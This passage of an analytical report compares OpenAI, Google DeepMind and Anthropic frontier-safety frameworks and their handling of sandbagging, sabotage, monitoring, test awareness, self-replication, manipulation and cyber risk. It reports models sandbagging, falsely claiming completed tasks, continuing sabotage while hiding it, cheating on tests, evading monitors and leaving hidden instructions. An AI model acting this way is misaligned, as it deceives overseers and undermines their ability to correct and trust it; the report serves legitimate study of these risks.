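GPT-5.4 Thinking sandbagged only when Apollo gave it an explicit goal. Its accuracy then fell by 6 percentage points, as with earlier models. Without such a goal, it often seemed to recognise the scenario as a test and decide against manipulating its score.

GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag on any of Apollo's sandbagging tests. It answered every question correctly on two versions of one test, and it scored 99.6% on another that gave it an incentive to score below 50%. But on the latter test, it showed at least moderate awareness that it was in an alignment evaluation in 52% of samples with the incentive and in none without it. It sometimes identified the test as one for sandbagging or deception. The high scores may therefore reflect honesty, or only that the model recognized it was being tested. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed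 an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy did not fall when Apollo gave it an incentive to answer incorrectly. Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI warned that the lower rate could mean Sol was less aware of tests or that its awareness was harder to see. In one of Apollo's sandbagging assessments, Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples.

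The figures for test awareness are hard to compare across cards. OpenAI reported 22.1% for GPT-5.5 in that model's own card, but 43% for a version of it in the GPT-5.6 card. Apollo may have used a different version of the model or a different mix of tests. Comparisons within a single card are more reliable because Apollo is more likely to have tested those models in the same way.

### Sabotage under a sandbagging heading

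The sandbagging updates also cover sabotage, a different ability. Apollo told each model to damage another AI model through short machine-learning tasks in an isolated environment. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 0.88 out of 1 on the best of its ten attempts at each task, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex also outperformed human machine-learning experts.

These results show that the model had many of the technical skills needed for sabotage, but not that it was inclined to use them, because Apollo had instructed it to do so. The tests also did not measure whether it could hide sabotage from realistic monitoring or carry it out over a long research project.

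GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.74 on the best-of-ten measure and 0.56 on average. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI published only the average, 0.67. This was an increase, since the strongest earlier versions that Apollo tested alongside GPT-5.5 averaged 0.61 and 0.55. Comparing the 0.67 with the 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex would wrongly suggest a decline, because the two scores use different measures. Apollo also tested GPT-5.6 Sol for sabotage, but OpenAI gave no score in its update for that model.

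The category a result is placed under matters because OpenAI lists a different response for each Research Category. Some of Apollo's tasks involved planting hidden flaws in another model, which is closer to undermining safeguards than to sandbagging. If OpenAI had treated the GPT-5.3-Codex results as evidence of undermining safeguards, the potential response would have been to ensure that its case for the safeguards holds up against that behaviour. OpenAI could reasonably object that the category requires both ability and propensity, and that a model instructed to commit sabotage has shown only ability when it complies.

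### Whether OpenAI corrected for sandbagging

OpenAI's listed response to sandbagging is to use a test that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's true ability. None of the five sandbagging updates in the table reports a corrected test score.

For GPT-5.3-Codex, correcting for sandbagging might have made little difference in biology or cybersecurity, because OpenAI already treated the model as High in both. It could have mattered more in AI self-improvement, where OpenAI ruled out High based on the model's test results. OpenAI did not say whether it had allowed for sandbagging in those results. Apollo had found sandbagging on capability questions rather than on research engineering tests, so there is no direct evidence that the self-improvement scores were too low, although a cautious upper bound is meant for cases where the true score is uncertain.

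OpenAI already uses an upper bound for a related problem, which is that a model can appear less capable than it is when it declines to answer. When OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77%, just below the experts' consensus score of 80%, but it passed 80% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct.

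Sandbagging is harder to correct for because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake. Apollo's comparison of the two conditions gives a rough estimate of its effect, such as the 6-point fall for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI could add 6 points to its own results as a precaution, but this might be the wrong adjustment for a test with different questions and no incentive to do badly. Leaving the scores alone was defensible for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which sandbagged only when it had an explicit goal, but harder to justify for GPT-5.3-Codex, which sometimes sandbagged without one.

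METR came closer to the listed response when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It checked whether deliberate sabotage or sandbagging had affected its results and concluded that neither had a significant effect. METR had access to the model's reasoning in some of its assessments. The check was a useful safeguard for one set of results, but an outside evaluator ran it, and OpenAI has no rule requiring it for every capability test.

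### AISI's tests for undermining safeguards

AISI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage safety research while working as an AI research agent. Without prompting, Sol did not refuse any of the research tasks, and AISI confirmed no cases of sabotage. AISI then placed Sol in tasks where sabotage had already begun. Sol actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs, the same rate as GPT-5.5 and lower than GPT-5.4's 2%. In 76% of the runs where Sol continued, it reasoned about the sabotage but did not reveal it to the user.

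AISI treated this as initial evidence against a strong tendency to deliberately sabotage safety research. It advised caution because the tests covered few scenarios and Sol recognised them as tests in 3.2% of the unprompted runs and 9% of the others. Some comparisons between Sol and the older models are also less reliable because AISI could read Sol's full reasoning but not theirs.

AISI saw more rule-breaking in its cybersecurity tests, where Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. In one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at AISI. OpenAI published this finding on 9 July. The Hugging Face attack, disclosed later that month, was far more serious, but in both cases a model's attempt to cheat on a test affected systems outside the test. The update therefore contained an early sign of a real problem, although nobody could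 have predicted the scale of the attack from that one alert.

AISI also studied how well people and other AI systems could monitor Sol. Monitors that read its reasoning remained effective, while those that saw only its actions were much less reliable. When AISI gave Sol impossible targets in machine-learning tasks, in its reasoning it often called its own methods cheating, but it played them down or left them out when describing its solution to the user. It also seemed to anticipate some checks, and sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid them. Sol could partly control what it wrote in its reasoning, but AISI found no evidence that this made monitoring that reasoning ineffective.

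Monitoring of this kind works only if the model needs to write down its reasoning. AISI estimated that Sol could handle mathematics tasks of about 3.6 minutes without writing down its reasoning, up from 2.3 minutes for GPT-5.5. AISI considered this favourable because it was below the trend that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had estimated for the best public models.

OpenAI treated Sol as High in both biology and cybersecurity, which meets the condition for its response to undermining safeguards. Its published account of Sol's safeguards deals mainly with misuse by people. It describes refusals, classifiers that block dangerous answers, and tests of attempts to get round them. The update on undermining safeguards doesn't explain how OpenAI's safeguards would withstand a model that hides its own cheating. The card is a public summary of a longer internal report, so OpenAI may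 have explained this privately.

OpenAI's later monitoring of Astra is consistent with AISI's results, because the monitors read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. But OpenAI attributed its stronger internal controls to the Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber capability, not to AISI's research.

### A harder problem with Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra could sandbag without its monitors noticing, though it found this only in adversarial tests that pushed the model to evade them. Astra was also better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI had seen no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary text, which suggested that the danger might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

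Even so, the result exposes a weakness in OpenAI's listed response, which depends on someone finding the sandbagging first. If a model can sandbag undetected, a test that finds no sandbagging is less reassuring. OpenAI might then need a cautious upper bound on the model's capabilities even without direct evidence of sandbagging, at least in categories where it rates the model below Critical. OpenAI concluded that it needed ways to check alignment beyond reading the model's reasoning. That research is sensible, but it doesn't settle how OpenAI should interpret capability scores in the meantime.

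The trade publication Forkast reported that Apollo had found test awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 16% for Sol if Apollo ran the two models at different settings. Transformer, a publication about AI, noted the concern that Astra might behave well only to pass its alignment tests. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the card to acknowledge that observing no failures did not prove the model reliable in every setting.

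### Evidence on autonomous replication

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* provides some of the clearest evidence on autonomous replication. The institute tests models for abilities they would need to evade human control, including self-replication. The success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

AISI measured this on component tasks in controlled settings, so the result doesn't mean that a model could spread across the internet in six out of ten attempts. If an operation needed five independent steps and the model had a 60% chance of completing each, it would finish all five about 8% of the time. A real model might do better by retrying failed steps, or worse if someone tried to stop it.

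The results satisfy part of OpenAI's measurability criterion, since they show that testers can measure component skills and track progress over time. The criterion also requires a link to severe harm, which is still missing because successful replication doesn't show how much damage the copies could do. In 2023, a 5% success rate would have been a good reason to leave the risk in the watch tier. At 60%, the main reason left is that nobody has shown how replication would lead to severe harm.

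In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tried to connect a measurement with a threat model called "rogue replication", in which AI systems can acquire and keep the resources they need to operate without humans, and evade shutdown. METR estimated that the model could complete software tasks of about 2 hours 42 minutes with a 50% success rate, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. On the existing trend, OpenAI's models were unlikely to reach 20 hours within six months. METR thought that even 20 hours would not be enough, because rogue replication seemed to involve activities much harder than 20-hour tasks. It concluded that further development was unlikely to make this threat possible within six months unless progress sped up significantly.

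This argument can help rule out the danger, but a model that exceeded 20 hours would not necessarily be able to replicate and survive on its own. The argument still nearly meets OpenAI's criterion, because METR stated a threat, chose a measure and explained what a low result would mean. OpenAI published the assessment under AI self-improvement rather than as a Research Category Update, so readers who looked only at the updates would have missed it.

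METR's six months ended in May 2026. Its later estimate for Sol had such a wide interval that METR could no longer be confident the leading OpenAI model was below 20 hours. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reported METR's judgement that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but gave no equivalent conclusion about rogue replication.

OpenAI has not promoted autonomous replication to a Tracked Category. The evidence doesn't clearly require promotion, and METR's conclusion in November 2025 was a reason to wait. But that conclusion had expired, and AISI's success rates had risen twelvefold. An update would have let OpenAI explain why the risk should stay in the watch tier.

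### A separate channel for real incidents

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI introduced a scheme for tracking, investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, employees can flag a possible incident, and safety and alignment teams then investigate it and decide whether to make it public. OpenAI designed the process so that it could report a case before it fully understood the cause. The most complex investigations, including those that involve other organisations, have their own category, which would have included the Hugging Face attack.

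OpenAI released six reports with the scheme, on cases dating back to October 2025. The cases included models hiding mistakes from users, leaving instructions for future versions of themselves, and using websites or software repositories to communicate. In one case, an unreleased model passed on unauthorised instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal cheating. Several of these cases are relevant to undermining safeguards, and they arose in OpenAI's own work with its models rather than in tests that Apollo or AISI designed to provoke bad behaviour.

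The scheme followed criticism of OpenAI's earlier failure to disclose unauthorised activity by its agents. Reuters had reported that the agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew about it but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It then promised to write criteria for disclosing unauthorised activity that fell short of a security breach.

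The Research Category Updates and the new reports have different strengths. Apollo and AISI can run the same test on several models and compare how often each misbehaves. A report on a real incident can reveal behaviour that testers didn't think to look for, but it doesn't show how common that behaviour is. OpenAI warned that the six reports were not a complete list and did not reflect the full range or severity of incidents covered by the scheme. Its own staff also decide which cases to publish.

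The scheme lets OpenAI disclose an incident without waiting for the next model's system card. But the process, as The Business Times described it, ends with a decision about publication. If several incidents suggested that models were getting better at defeating safeguards, someone at OpenAI would still have to bring that pattern to the Safety Advisory Group before a Research Category could change.

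## Google DeepMind's exploratory risks: manipulation and misalignment

Google DeepMind labels poorly understood risks "exploratory" and includes them in the main body of its safety framework, rather than in a separate list like OpenAI's Research Categories. It has given this label to two risks, harmful manipulation and misalignment. Harmful manipulation is the misuse of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that cause large-scale harm. Misalignment, in this framework, is mainly the danger that a model will undermine human control.

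Google DeepMind lists four editions of the framework on its website. The table shows the status of each risk in each edition.

| Edition | Harmful manipulation | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Absent | Named under "future work" |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Absent | "Exploratory section" on deceptive alignment, with two levels |
| 3.0, September 2025 | One level, marked "exploratory" | "Exploratory approach", with levels that are "illustrative only" |
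| 3.1, April 2026 | One level, still marked "exploratory" | A "Tracked Capability Level" with its own duties |

### The first edition's list of future work

The first edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine-learning research and development. In each domain the company set at least one Critical Capability Level (CCL), its name for a capability threshold. To set a CCL, it works out the main ways a model could cause harm and identifies the smallest set of abilities the model would need to cause it.

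The first version of Google DeepMind's framework did not cover manipulation. It listed misalignment only among risks that might be added later, along with chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, which the company already tested for. Google DeepMind wrote that AI systems acting adversarially against humans might require new evaluations and controls.

That list of future work had no exit condition or review date, a sign that risks could stay on it indefinitely, yet both items entered the framework nine months later, in version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). The company widened biosecurity to cover all CBRN threats, two months before OpenAI moved nuclear risk down to its watch tier.

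Google DeepMind removed autonomy as a domain in the same edition. Its threshold had described a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware, much like OpenAI's autonomous replication. The company said that the new misalignment section covered most of the advanced risk, and that ordinary deployment safeguards and modest security would be enough against misuse. But replication and acquiring resources don't appear in either of the new misalignment levels, so an ability that had its own threshold in 2024 became, at most, an implied part of an exploratory risk.

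### The February 2025 plan for deceptive alignment

Google DeepMind defined deceptive alignment as the risk that AI systems "purposefully undermine human control". It gave no opinion on how likely this was, but wanted to prepare for it. Its two levels for this risk concern instrumental reasoning, a model's ability to reason about how to achieve an aim, including a hidden one. The levels depend on how far this reasoning lets the model work out and use relevant details of its deployment (situational awareness) and get around basic oversight (stealth).

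A model reaches Level 1 when it has enough of both that, without extra safeguards, Google DeepMind cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. For this level, the company proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought in high-stakes deployments. A model reaches Level 2 when the company cannot detect or rule out the danger even with monitoring. The company had no response ready for Level 2 and described it as a subject of active research.

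The company also outlined how a developer could justify using such a model with a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. For a model below Level 1, the developer would argue that the model isn't capable of substantially undermining control. For a model at Level 1, the developer would argue that the monitor would catch any attempt. Testers would check the claim about the monitor with a control evaluation, in which they try to defeat the safeguards. If the monitor kept missing hidden sabotage in these tests, the model would count as Level 2 even if it had never misbehaved in real use.

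An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to prove a model's intentions are good, because the safety case must hold even if the model is trying to undermine control. The "cannot rule out" wording is also more cautious than OpenAI's handling of long-range autonomy, where OpenAI treated a lack of evidence as a reason not to apply a safeguard. However, Google DeepMind presented the framework's safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether other companies did something similar.

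Google DeepMind (2025) attributed the new edition in its announcement to work with experts in industry, academia and government. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted that the edition came out the week before an international AI summit in Paris. The summit may explain the date, but the company had already named misalignment as a possible addition in May 2024.

### A threshold for harmful manipulation

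Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation on 22 September 2025, in version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). A model reaches the new CCL if its interactions with people can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, and if the company reasonably expects this to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The framework doesn't name the high-stakes situations.

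Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the addition of manipulation to the framework built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by El-Sayed and colleagues as the basis of its threat model. The paper separates process harms from outcome harms. A process harm occurs when a model bypasses someone's rational judgement, even if nothing else follows. An outcome harm is a result of the manipulation, such as lost money, injury or damage to democracy. Google DeepMind's framework focuses on outcome harms, and its experts concentrated on the high-risk areas where they thought severe harm was most likely.

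The threshold carries the same main duties as the thresholds for CBRN and cyber misuse. If a model reaches it, the company must develop safeguards and a safety case, and an internal governance body must approve the safety case before external release. Google DeepMind also recommended the same protection against model theft, Security Level 2 on a scale from the research institute RAND. It advised against costlier security because it expected harm from manipulation to develop more slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

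For this risk, "exploratory" therefore means that the threshold may change, but the duties apply in the meantime. These duties go much further than what OpenAI kept for persuasion, which it had removed from its framework five months earlier. But one of Google DeepMind's general rules for misuse could weaken the duties in practice. It lets the company consider, when judging whether a release is acceptable, whether another company's public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards. If a competitor had already released a highly manipulative model, Google DeepMind could argue that its own would add little risk.

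### Testing Gemini for manipulation

Google DeepMind tests models against an alert threshold set slightly below a CCL, to flag those that may reach the CCL before the next assessment. In November 2025, it reported that Gemini 3 Pro was more manipulative than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more manipulative than earlier models. The model was below the alert threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that, on measures of belief change, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 compared with a baseline without AI, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of people changed their beliefs without AI, the odds would be 0.25. An odds ratio of 3.6 would raise the odds to 0.9, so about 47% would change their beliefs.

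That would be a large effect, but 3.6 is the highest ratio the company found, so the typical effect was probably smaller. The model again stayed below the alert threshold, but the card doesn't give the threshold, so readers can't tell whether 3.6 was close to it. The result also covers only beliefs, while the CCL requires changes in behaviour too.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) said it had based its manipulation tests of Gemini 3 Pro on evaluations from its wider research on the subject. A test of belief change is closer to the feared harm than OpenAI's ChangeMyView scores, but it doesn't show how much harm would result if thousands of people used the model to manipulate others.

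The same problem affects the company's other misuse thresholds, which it redefined in September 2025 around expected real-world harm. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold for CBRN. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the redefined threshold, even though it outscored Deep Think on one set of biology questions. The new definitions may be more accurate, but they make it harder for outsiders to tell from a test score whether a model is near a threshold.

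Another relevant measure is how readily a model tries to persuade people of harmful things. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that in August 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models attempted persuasion almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics, and less often on unambiguously harmful ones. In the follow-up, GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had worsened. This suggests that ordinary safeguards might not stop someone from misusing a Gemini model below Google DeepMind's threshold. It doesn't bear directly on the threshold itself, which concerns how well a model can manipulate people.

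### Misalignment levels become "illustrative only"

Google DeepMind became more tentative about misalignment in September 2025. It called monitoring a model's reasoning "one possible mitigation", after calling it "an effective mitigation" in February. It also described the misalignment section as "illustrative only", dropped the passage on safety cases, and set no conditions for accepting the risk. It left misalignment off its list of risk domains because of its "exploratory nature", but included harmful manipulation, which was also labelled exploratory.

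At the same time, Google DeepMind strengthened the rules for models that can speed up AI research. Flynn and colleagues argued that such models pose a misalignment risk because they might act without direction, and because companies would probably use them to develop and deploy other AI systems. A model that reaches one of the AI research thresholds needs an approved safety case before large-scale internal use and before external release. The company therefore tied its firm requirements on misalignment to a model's research ability, for which it considered its methods less immature than those for stealth and situational awareness.

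Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind had updated its framework to account for models that might stop humans from shutting them down or modifying them. Flynn and colleagues had already described the change in similar terms. But version 3.0 of the framework doesn't mention shutdown, and its illustrative levels required no action. Readers of the news could easily have thought that Google DeepMind had moved the risk to a higher tier, when it had made the section covering that risk less binding.

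### Results on stealth and situational awareness

Google DeepMind kept testing for the illustrative levels and reported the results alongside those for its fully tracked risks. It relied on a threat model by Phuong and colleagues (2025), which describes how a misaligned model might cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. To succeed, the model would need basic situational awareness and stealth comparable to that of the most skilled humans.

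Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. It concluded that the model had reached neither instrumental reasoning level. The report describes five stealth tests, but its summary of results includes only four.

In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as Gemini 3 Pro on stealth but better on situational awareness. According to Google DeepMind, it succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no other model had solved consistently: "max tokens", "context size mod" and "oversight frequency". The names suggest that these challenges concern a model's technical limits and how often someone checks on it. The company judged the model below the alert threshold because its performance on the other challenges was inconsistent.

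Under the threat model, the weak stealth results are more reassuring than the inconsistent results on situational awareness, because a model needs only basic awareness to be dangerous. Gemini 3.1 Pro may already have had some of that awareness. If so, the safety margin rested mostly on weak stealth, and the card gives no new stealth score. Apollo's work on sandbagging also shows that low scores are less reassuring if a model can recognise a test and do badly on purpose.

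Google DeepMind ran related tests on two successive models and published a conclusion each time, although version 3.0 of its framework set no conditions the results had to meet. This is still a better public record than OpenAI has for most of its Research Categories.

### A lower threshold in April 2026

Google DeepMind introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) on 17 April 2026, in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A TCL is a threshold below a CCL, at which a model could cause "significant but not severe" harm if the company took no precautions. TCLs differ from OpenAI's similarly named Tracked Categories, which are the risks OpenAI fully tracks.

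Google DeepMind set one TCL for CBRN, one for misalignment, and none for cybersecurity or harmful manipulation. It wrote that it might add more as its threat modelling develops, but didn't specify what evidence would justify adding one.

The misalignment TCL is called Stealth and Situational Awareness, and its definition is almost identical to the old Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. What changed is that the company now has duties connected with it:

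- It assesses each new frontier model against the TCL before the first external release, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It assesses a later version again if the model has become capable enough to undermine the earlier judgement about risk.
- If a model reaches the TCL, the company periodically assesses the remaining risk of misalignment. It includes high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research or building security systems.
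- An internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before external release or high-risk internal use.
- If internal use would be too risky without further safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning, the company must apply them.

These duties are lighter than those for a CCL. Google DeepMind doesn't require a safety case or recommend a security level for the TCL, and a model that reaches it doesn't have to meet the deployment conditions before development continues. The company can also accept the risk if it thinks the model is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities. That exception is hard to apply safely because a model reaches the TCL partly through situational awareness, which also helps it recognise an alignment test and behave well during it.

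A TCL still goes beyond a watch tier, because it combines a threshold with required testing and response. Google DeepMind therefore promoted misalignment to a lighter form of full tracking. It also dropped Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, which described a model that could undermine control despite monitoring. The higher thresholds in the combined domain now depend only on how much a model speeds up or automates AI research. A model that could evade monitoring but was mediocre at AI research would reach only the TCL.

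In version 3.0, Google DeepMind wrote that misaligned agents that became difficult to control could pose a risk of severe harm. It has since put this threat to human control in a tier for harm that is not severe. The threat model may explain the change, because a model can reach the TCL by getting around basic oversight, while Phuong and colleagues expect severe harm to require much greater stealth.

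Google DeepMind did not change the definition of the manipulation threshold in version 3.1 and kept its "exploratory" label. It raised the recommended security for all three misuse domains to Level 2+, which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. The company only recommends this level and can accept weaker security that it judges adequate, for instance because it matches the protection of similar models. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* therefore slightly overstates the change when it describes it as a commitment to a higher standard.

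The company has not said what would lead it to remove the "exploratory" label from manipulation. In September 2025 it promised to update the framework at least once a year, but in April 2026 it promised only to review it that often. The February 2025 edition named the councils that might approve a response to an alert, whereas version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function".

### What moved each risk

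The published test results don't explain the new manipulation threshold. Google DeepMind reported no sudden increase in manipulative ability before September 2025, and later found that Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly more manipulative than earlier models. The research it cited explains the threshold better, but not its timing. El-Sayed and colleagues published their paper in April 2024, a month before the first edition, and Google DeepMind thanked Seliem El-Sayed for contributing to that edition. The company then omitted manipulation from two editions.

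Outside pressure may explain some of the delay and the eventual change. The EU added harmful manipulation to its list of specified risks in July 2025, two months before version 3.0. Google DeepMind also wrote in that version that its yearly assessment would consider "systemic risk", a term from EU law. This evidence is circumstantial, and the company did not mention the EU when it explained the new threshold.

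Misalignment moved up mainly because Google DeepMind developed its threat model and tests. The company named the risk as future work, wrote provisional levels, adopted tests for the two abilities behind them, and then attached duties to the lower level. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gains in situational awareness came two months before the TCL, so new measurements may have added urgency. But the model had not reached the alert threshold, and the company did not cite its results as a reason. Flynn and colleagues wrote in their April 2026 update that the TCLs would help the company spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner.

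## Anthropic's capabilities to investigate: the case of cyber operations

In October 2024 Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, the only entry in its watch tier. It dropped the list when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its models were becoming much better at hacking during this period. A few weeks after dropping the list, Anthropic began withholding its strongest models from the public because of that ability, although no threshold in its policy required it to.

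### The October 2024 entry

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version of its safety framework, groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). At the time, all of the company's models had to meet ASL-2, a baseline that includes usage rules, training against harmful answers, and enough security to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 adds protection against persistent misuse and against the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by non-state groups. Anthropic set capability thresholds for two risks, CBRN weapons and automated AI research. A model that reached one of these thresholds needed at least part of ASL-3.

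Anthropic also promised to maintain a list of capabilities that required "significant investigation" and might need stronger safeguards than ASL-2. The only entry was cyber operations, which Anthropic defined as the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyberattacks. Its examples were discovering new ways to exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker), developing complex malware, and running extensive network intrusions that are hard to detect.

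For this entry, Anthropic promised to:

- consult experts on how models could both increase and reduce cyber threats;
- consider tiered access or phased release for models with advanced cyber capabilities;
- test models before or after release, including with specialised evaluations;
- document "any salient results" alongside its Capability Reports.

A Capability Report sets out Anthropic's case that a model is far enough below the thresholds. It goes to the chief executive and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it hoped to publish updates on cyber operations about every six months.

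These duties were more specific than the ones OpenAI later set for its Research Categories, because Anthropic committed to testing and gave an approximate interval of six months for updates. But Anthropic could release a model before testing it, decided which results were salient, and only hoped to meet the six-month interval.

For tracked risks such as CBRN, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. It had no such rule for cyber, so even an alarming test result would not have required stronger safeguards.

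Persuasion ranked even lower. Anthropic acknowledged the risk in another footnote but thought the capability was not understood well enough to include in its commitments.

### Why Anthropic set no threshold

In 2024 Anthropic said that the right threshold and safeguards for cyber capabilities were unclear. It added that stronger safeguards might be unnecessary by the time models had these capabilities, for example because defenders could use similar ones. It planned to keep assessing the risk and to set both the threshold and the safeguards in a future edition of its framework.

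The argument about defence distinguishes cyber operations from CBRN weapons. Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences against CBRN weapons to improve enough to offset the danger. A model that finds a flaw in a web browser can help the browser's maker fix it, but attackers can use the same flaw until everyone has installed the fix. The argument is therefore a better reason to give defenders access first than to have no safeguards.

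Anthropic had also set a threshold too early before. Its 2023 policy used autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, partly to have some threshold in place while the company learned more about the threat. By October 2024, Anthropic had concluded that models at that level wouldn't need ASL-3 safeguards. It replaced the threshold with a checkpoint, which would prompt more testing and faster preparation but not automatically require stronger safeguards.

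Anthropic could have given cyber a checkpoint too. It had already tested Claude 3 for cyber capabilities earlier in 2024. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's comparison of company policies with government guidance, notes that the Claude 3 model card had a specific ASL-3 boundary for each domain tested, including cyber. Such a boundary might have been crude, but Anthropic could have used it to decide when to investigate cyber capabilities more closely.

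### From unchanged wording to removal

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, dated 14 May 2025, kept the entry word for word. In the March 2025 update, Anthropic had also promised to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it moved to a higher set of safeguards. This gave its watch tier an event that would trigger a review, which OpenAI's watch tier lacks.

That happened on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Until then, all of its models had been at ASL-2. Anthropic was therefore due to reconsider its thresholds, and could have added one for cyber.

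The next edition, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four rows: known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The table has no row for cyber, and the policy no longer lists capabilities to investigate. Nuclear and radiological weapons, which had been part of the CBRN threshold, are also missing from the table.

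Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, changing its thresholds for novel biological weapons and automated research, among other things, but did not add cyber operations. The policy's changelog covers every edition since 2023 but never mentions the cyber entry or its removal. For version 3.0, it describes a "comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to a separate announcement for the reasoning.

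In 2024 Anthropic envisaged two outcomes for the cyber operations entry, either a threshold with safeguards or evidence that stronger safeguards were unnecessary. The 2026 policy contains neither. The table below shows the policy alongside the main events.

| Date | Cyber in Anthropic's policy | Evidence or decision |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Listed for investigation | Anthropic had already tested Claude 3 against a cyber boundary |
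| November 2025 | Still listed | Anthropic reported a cyber-espionage campaign that used Claude |
| February 2026 | Removed | Anthropic published its first Risk Report, which covered the four remaining risks |
| April 2026 | Absent | Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Absent | A newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Absent | Models attacked real targets on the internet during a test by AISI |
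| August 2026 | Absent | Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk, mainly because of that test |

### The criteria behind the 2026 list

Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, gives general reasons that may explain the removal. Under version 3.0, the company publishes such a report every three to six months to assess the danger from its models and the strength of its safeguards. In the first one, Anthropic argued that concentrating on a few risks would produce better safeguards and analysis than "spreading ourselves thin". It left the use of its models in cyberattacks to its Threat Intelligence research, which monitors such use to help develop defences.

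Anthropic prioritizes risks that are both likely and potentially very damaging, and those where AI clearly adds danger. It gives less weight to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there is reason to expect AI to change that. It also considers how hard a risk is to detect early, because prevention matters more when there is little warning.

The company doesn't apply these criteria to cyber in the report, but cyber might fall short of them. Cyberattacks are common, but none has caused damage on the scale Anthropic now has in mind, which it describes as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. They also give some warning, because investigators can watch criminals adopt new tools, whereas a bioterrorist might need to succeed only once.

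Other criteria favour including cyber. By 2026 there was good reason to expect AI to change the historical pattern, and much of the evidence came from Anthropic's own research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog review of the company's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz found it odd to leave cyber out of the core threats "even now". He understood the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought Anthropic needed to deal with them in practice.

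His objection is strong, because hacking ability also affects the risks that Anthropic does assess. A model that can break into computers is better able to sabotage its developer, and a thief with such a model might find it easier to steal other models. OpenAI put sandbagging and undermining safeguards on its watch list for a similar reason.

### What attackers did with Claude

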